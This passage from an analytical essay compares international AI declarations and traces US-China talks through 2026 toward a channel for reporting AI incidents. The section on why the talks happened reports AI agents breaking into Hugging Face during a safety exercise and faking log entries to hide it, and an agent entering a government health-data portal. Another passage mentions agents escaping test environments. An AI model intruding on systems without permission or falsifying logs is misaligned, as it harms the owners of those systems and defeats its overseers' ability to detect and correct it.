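| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 | Yes | No | Accidents, unintended behaviour |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 | No | Yes | Harm to information integrity |
| REAIM outcome, 2026 | 35 | No | No | Mostly principles of conduct |
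| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 29 | Yes | Yes | Catastrophic harm, loss of control, cyber and biological risks |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | Yes | No | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of oversight |

The table counts states only and leaves out the EU and other organisations.

### What has to count for the claim to hold

Of all the joint texts on AI, the UN resolution of March 2024 is the most widely adopted, well ahead of the New Delhi declaration, which has the longest list of adherents among the summit declarations. Counting only texts that name a danger weakens the summits' case further, because it excludes the New Delhi declaration but not the UN resolution. The UN resolution also comes first among texts that both the United States and China joined, followed by the call to action from The Hague, which had about twice as many governments as the Bletchley declaration.

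The summit declarations are the most widely adopted only among texts that warn of catastrophic harm. No other text in the table contains such a warning, so calling them the most widely adopted means little more than that they are the only ones. Twenty-nine countries backed the Bletchley declaration, or 50 counting the 21 EU members that backed it only through the Union. It would be more informative to say that 29 governments, including those of the two leading AI powers, have jointly stated that AI could cause a catastrophe.

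One could fairly say that the military declarations and UN resolutions aren't confidence-building measures, since most of them consist of statements, but the same reasoning rules out the Bletchley Declaration. Among texts that ask governments to disclose something about themselves, the Political Declaration has the most endorsing states, but it was never likely to reassure China, which has not endorsed it. The only arrangement of this kind between rivals is the one Washington and Beijing announced in 2026.

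### Geneva and Lima

Two weeks after Bletchley, Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit, and issued no joint statement. American officials said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. Both sides described the exchange politely, but they held no second round while Biden was in office.

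Biden and Xi went further at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed that armed forces should develop AI prudently and consider its potential risks. The nuclear statement was declaratory, since neither country offered a way to check how its nuclear forces use AI. But it concerned the most dangerous decision either government could make, and it described conduct, which the Bletchley risk passage does not.

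The American government had been trying to get wider agreement on human control over nuclear weapons. The first version of its Political Declaration contained a longer passage on the subject, which the government dropped in November 2023. Similar wording appeared in the REAIM blueprint that China declined to endorse in September 2024. Two months later, China accepted a shorter sentence when the only other party was the United States. This suggests that China's absence from a multilateral text, including the Seoul Ministerial Statement, is weak evidence that it objects to what the text says about danger.

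### A channel for AI incidents

The next talks involved different officials and a different American president. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, says Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two delegations. UDN calls this the first AI dialogue, which leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva.

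A day later, Trump and Xi finished a summit in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says it ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had earlier announced plans for an incident line. The two governments then published parallel accounts of what they had agreed, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In both, the governments establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agree to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

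The accounts differ slightly. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", whereas China's State Council put it in November. The White House also used "super intelligence", or SI, President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and said the leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text kept "AI". These differences hardly matter for a hotline, but they show that there was no single text for both sides to sign.

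A working channel between the US and China would be a proper confidence-building measure. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche described the problem it could solve. An AI agent that has escaped its test environment can look a lot like a foreign intelligence service. If American agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, or the reverse, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack.

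But the governments had settled almost none of the details. According to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), the White House document doesn't specify how the channel would operate, which agencies would run it or which incidents would require its use. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the Straits Times article, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

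In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, so that it knew what to warn the other about. The two governments would then need a common threshold for passing on a warning, and probably technical staff to handle the messages. Triolo added that the channel's survival in times of tension would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

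Two Brookings researchers told VOA which incidents should qualify. Kyle Chan expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's network and forcing it to close. Melanie Sisson separated accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and thought that anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. China refused an American hotline call in 2023, which suggests that even a well-designed channel might fail when it is most needed.

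### Did the November exchange take place?

There appears to be no public report that the November dialogue took place. UDN, the only outlet to give an exact date, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article from 24 November, still describes the next dialogue as due that month. The governments might have met without announcing it, or postponed the meeting. China's commerce ministry announced the September dialogue only afterwards, at a regular press conference, so the lack of an announcement soon after 27 November is weak evidence that the dialogue didn't happen.

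Trump and Xi themselves discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. This was probably not the promised exchange, since Caixin was still expecting the dialogue five days later. Bessent had set out what he wanted from the talks in a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". If they did, rivals would be adopting a mild form of the workshop's proposal on evaluation sharing.

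Shenzhen produced another statement. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*) quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is much broader than the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, but also much vaguer, because almost any operation involves a human somewhere.

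The Chinese account is less specific and does not mention armed forces in the remark quoted. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Beijing may have said more elsewhere, but the evidence for a military agreement seems to be largely Bessent's description of it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

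In the same week, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, so Bessent's department was tightening controls on Chinese AI while leading the American side of the dialogue. Washington had imposed similar restrictions two weeks before Bletchley, and China came to the meeting both times.

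The presidents were next scheduled to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, for the fourth time in 2026, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

### What brought the talks about?

The AI incidents of 2026 explain much of the September agreement. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and faked log entries to try to cover their tracks. The Australian government later reported that an agent from OpenAI had got into one of its portals for health data. Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal channel for communicating about dangers such as uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, Arab48 reports. Triolo thought the channel would most likely be used when an agent got into websites or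 other online systems without permission.

Trump's public position also changed that autumn. Before the September summit, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After Shenzhen, he said both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited by Mint. It's hard to know how much weight to give either remark.

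The incidents can't fully explain the talks, however, because the two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, before any such incident. They also had ordinary diplomatic reasons to add AI to the agenda. Officials needed subjects the leaders could agree on for four presidential meetings in one year, and a channel for accidents requires neither side to slow its AI development. Chan said Trump's confidence in America's lead gave him "more leeway" to approve such talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results in September might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He also said dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure by helping both governments understand the risks of advanced AI.

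The case for the summits' influence rests mostly on timing and similar concerns. Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI two weeks after their governments both signed the Bletchley Declaration, and it may have helped that China had just treated the subject as legitimate. The dangers Bessent listed also resemble the declaration's concerns about control and cybersecurity. But anyone reading the news in September 2026 would have listed the same dangers, and Xi's own 2023 initiative already included keeping AI under human control.

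American and Chinese officials don't seem to have cited Bletchley in connection with any of these steps. The passages on AI in the two governments' September accounts don't mention it, nor do Bessent's reported remarks in November. The Trump administration's silence isn't very informative, because it had little reason to credit a British summit that its predecessor attended. The White House account of Lima is more informative, because Biden's officials had good reason to be proud of Bletchley. They presented the leaders' agreement on AI as building on the bilateral dialogue and on the two countries' co-sponsorship of each other's UN resolutions.

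The people involved were mostly different too. China sent its science ministry to Bletchley, its foreign ministry to Geneva and a vice premier in charge of trade to the 2026 dialogue. The commerce secretary led the American side at Bletchley, White House and State Department officials led it in Geneva, and the treasury secretary led it in 2026. Governments pass papers between departments, but nobody who negotiated the incident channel had to defend a position they had personally taken at Bletchley.

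Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* offers little evidence that the summits gave China and the United States a common vocabulary. People close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short in September, so the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. The article suggests they start by agreeing on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control, because they couldn't coordinate further without agreed definitions. Ministers at Seoul had begun to answer those questions in 2024, but China didn't join their statement. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, but it doesn't define either term.
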